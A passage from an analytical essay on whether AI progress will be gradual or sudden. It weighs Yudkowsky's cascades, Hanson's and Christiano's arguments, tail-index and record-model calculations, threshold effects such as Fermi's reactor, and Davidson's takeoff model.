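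The gap between humans and chimpanzees may not have come from a single insight. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, attributed it to a cascade, in which one improvement made the next more likely. He described a later cascade in which farming made trade regular, trade led to records of debts, and those records led to writing. He used the word *insight* only for knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did.

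Cascades matter because the earlier portfolio calculations assume that inventions succeed or fail independently. Suppose ten related methods each make training 1.5 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 58-fold. If researchers find one a year, efficiency rises steadily over a decade. If the first makes the other nine easy to find, one team might have all ten within a year. Each method would look ordinary in a list of gains by size, and citation counts would not show that the ten could arrive together.

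Yudkowsky also saw a limit to this process. Insights can lead to other insights, but nobody can repeat Newton's steps to calculus and get a second calculus twice as powerful.

### One large event or two

In reply to the AlphaGo Zero argument, Hanson said that one large advance in AI should hardly change anyone's estimate of how such advances are distributed, just as one very large terrorist attack or earthquake should hardly change estimates for those events. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

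The Hill estimator from an earlier section can show how much one advance changes the estimated tail index. Suppose researchers estimate an index of 2 from 50 advances, then find another worth 100 times the cut-off. With an index of 2, the logarithms of the 50 values, after dividing each value by the cut-off, add up to 25. The new advance adds ln(100), or 4.6, so the index falls to 51 / 29.6, or 1.72. The table also gives the result for a starting index of 1.

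| | Starting index of 2 | Starting index of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Index after one such advance | 1.72 | 0.93 |
| Index after two | 1.52 | 0.88 |
| Estimated frequency of such advances after one | 3.6 times higher | 1.4 times higher |
| Estimated frequency after two | 9 times higher | 1.8 times higher |

Hanson's reply works well for someone who already believed in a very heavy tail, since the estimates in the right-hand column barely move. Someone who expected a thinner tail should react more strongly, because the estimated frequency of huge advances more than triples even though the index moves by only about one standard error. The comparison with earthquakes is limited because seismologists have long records of them, while the tail of AI advances is what is in dispute.

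Two jumps in a row are also stronger evidence than one, because people notice surprises selectively. Anyone who watches hundreds of tasks will eventually see a dramatic jump in one of them, even if jumps are rare.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later commented on Yudkowsky's essay that much the same could be said of OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, standard Transformer with a great deal of computation beat many specialised algorithms. This counts against Hanson's expectation that AI would need many specialised components. It is weaker evidence for sudden insights, because OpenAI was scaling up a design that others had already published.

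### Crowded fields

Christiano expects few sudden jumps in AI because so many people work on it. Researchers in a large, valuable field find the easy improvements quickly, and the rest arrive in small steps. A small field may miss an obvious improvement for years, which lets a newcomer with money make a big leap. On this view, the jump in Go occurred because a well-funded team entered an area that had previously attracted little spending. New approaches also usually start out worse than the old ones and improve faster, so outsiders can see them coming before they take the lead.

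The record model from an earlier section gives partial support. As the total number of ideas tried rises from K₁ to K₂, the expected number of records is ln(K₂/K₁). If a rich laboratory enters a neglected area and raises the total a hundredfold, it should find between four and five records in quick succession. With a tail index of 3, performance would typically rise nearly fivefold. In a crowded field where the total only doubles over the same period, the expected number of records is 0.7, and performance rises by about a quarter.

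But in this model, having more researchers does not by itself make a field's progress smoother. If the stock of ideas grows by 5 percent a year in both, a field with 100,000 researchers finds records no more often than a field with 100. The larger field progresses more smoothly only if its researchers spread out over more separate lines of search. Lu and colleagues found that attention is concentrated, which is a reason to doubt that researchers spread out this way.

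Critics also object that the answer depends on what counts as a field. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people worked on heavier-than-air flight, but many worked on flight if the field includes balloons and airships. If a small group made a breakthrough in AI with an unfamiliar technique, a defender of Christiano's view could define the field afterwards as that technique and say it had been uncrowded, which would make the view impossible to disprove.

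One way round this is to fix the boundary in advance, for example by including everyone who is attempting a given valuable task by any method. Christiano argues that on tasks people care about, leaps from unexpected directions account for only a small part of total progress. For well-studied problems in computer science, he informally guessed that about a tenth of the improvement, on a logarithmic scale, came from big jumps.

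Defining a technology broadly also has a drawback, because averaging over the whole category hides large individual advances. The atomic bomb might be a modest jump in an average over all military technology, but it mattered far more than that average would suggest.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. A field with many small, profitable improvements will attract many people, because ordinary researchers can make progress in it. The size of today's AI workforce may therefore reflect the kind of progress available now and provide little evidence about whether a very different approach exists.

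### Thresholds

Both sides of the argument so far assume that a small advance has a small effect. A reader's comment on Hanson's 2018 post gives the atomic bomb, the threshold case from an earlier section, as a counterexample. Many of the improvements behind the first bomb did not, on their own, increase the size of the largest explosion anyone could produce.

*Lumpiness* makes the same point in general terms. Steady progress can mean that each small insight makes an AI system a little better. It can also mean that most insights have no visible effect until the last missing one arrives, like the final gear that lets a machine turn. Progress would then jump even though no insight was unusually large, so one could not predict the jump from the sizes of past advances or their citations.

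The nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, a pile of uranium and graphite, illustrates how a threshold works. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. If k is below 1, one fission leads to k more, then k², and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − k). That total is 10 for a k of 0.9, 100 for 0.99 and about 1,700 for 0.9994. If k is 1 or above, the chain never dies out. According to *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, the pile first ran with a k of 1.0006, and its intensity doubled every two minutes. At that rate, its intensity would have grown about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before Fermi shut it down.

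Fermi had predicted the sudden jump. He calculated that the pile would reach the threshold between layers 56 and 57, and the rising readings on the day confirmed that it was close. AI researchers have no comparable theory, and Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact. A pile repeats the same reaction, while a self-improving AI would need a new improvement each time.

Some thresholds also depend on the choice of measure. Suppose an AI system has to complete every step of a task correctly, and it succeeds at each step with the same probability:

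| Success at each step | Success on a 100-step task | Longest task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

Someone who watches only the 100-step task sees an almost useless system become a reliable one. But the last column rises about tenfold each time, so someone tracking it could have predicted when the 100-step task would become feasible. The size of a bomb's explosion provides no such measure of partial success.

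Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the largest exception to gradual progress. He thinks there were strong physical reasons to expect a jump in that case, and that nobody has made an equally strong argument for AI. He argues that a somewhat worse AI system would usually be almost as valuable. The best reply may come from Hanson's own list of objections in *The Age of Em*, which says that humans overtook other primates mainly by sharing culture, and that sharing culture has "a plausible threshold effect". If so, a modest difference in brains had an enormous result, as the threshold argument predicts.

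A threshold makes a large, fast jump easier to explain, but it can make secrecy harder. If most of the necessary insights are public, whoever finds the last one is only one step ahead of its rivals. The finder would have a long lead only if it had kept many of the insights to itself, or if the first system to cross the threshold could increase its advantage before anyone else crossed it.

### When AI does the research

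AI progress could also become very fast without a large insight. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI systems take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and become significantly superhuman within another year. The essay compares this progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down.

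In the record model, automated researchers increase the number of ideas that a field tries. If the total number of ideas tried grows by 50 percent a year instead of 5 percent, records arrive about eight times as often. With a tail index of 3, performance then grows by about 14 percent a year on average, up from less than 2 percent. The average proportional gain from one record to the next stays the same, or shrinks over time if the tail is thinner than a power law.

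The faster growth lasts only if the number of ideas keeps growing faster. Suppose automation makes research ten times as productive in a single jump, and research output then grows by 5 percent a year as before. Records come about eight times as often as they otherwise would in the first year, but only about twice as often after ten years. In the long run, the field has tried ten times as many ideas as it otherwise would have, which makes performance 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, times as high.

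An outsider might find it hard to tell eight years' worth of ordinary records set in one year from a single very large advance. The difference matters to rivals because a company that keeps automated researchers to itself could build its lead from many modest advances, and a competitor who learned one of its secrets would then close only a small part of the gap.

All of this assumes that automated researchers search the same space of ideas as people. If they look somewhere new, the sizes of past advances are a poor guide to what they will find. AlphaGo Zero is a small example. It learned Go without human games, which led it to better methods than people had found. AI research is harder to explore this way because testing a new training method requires training a model, which takes far more compute than playing a game of Go.
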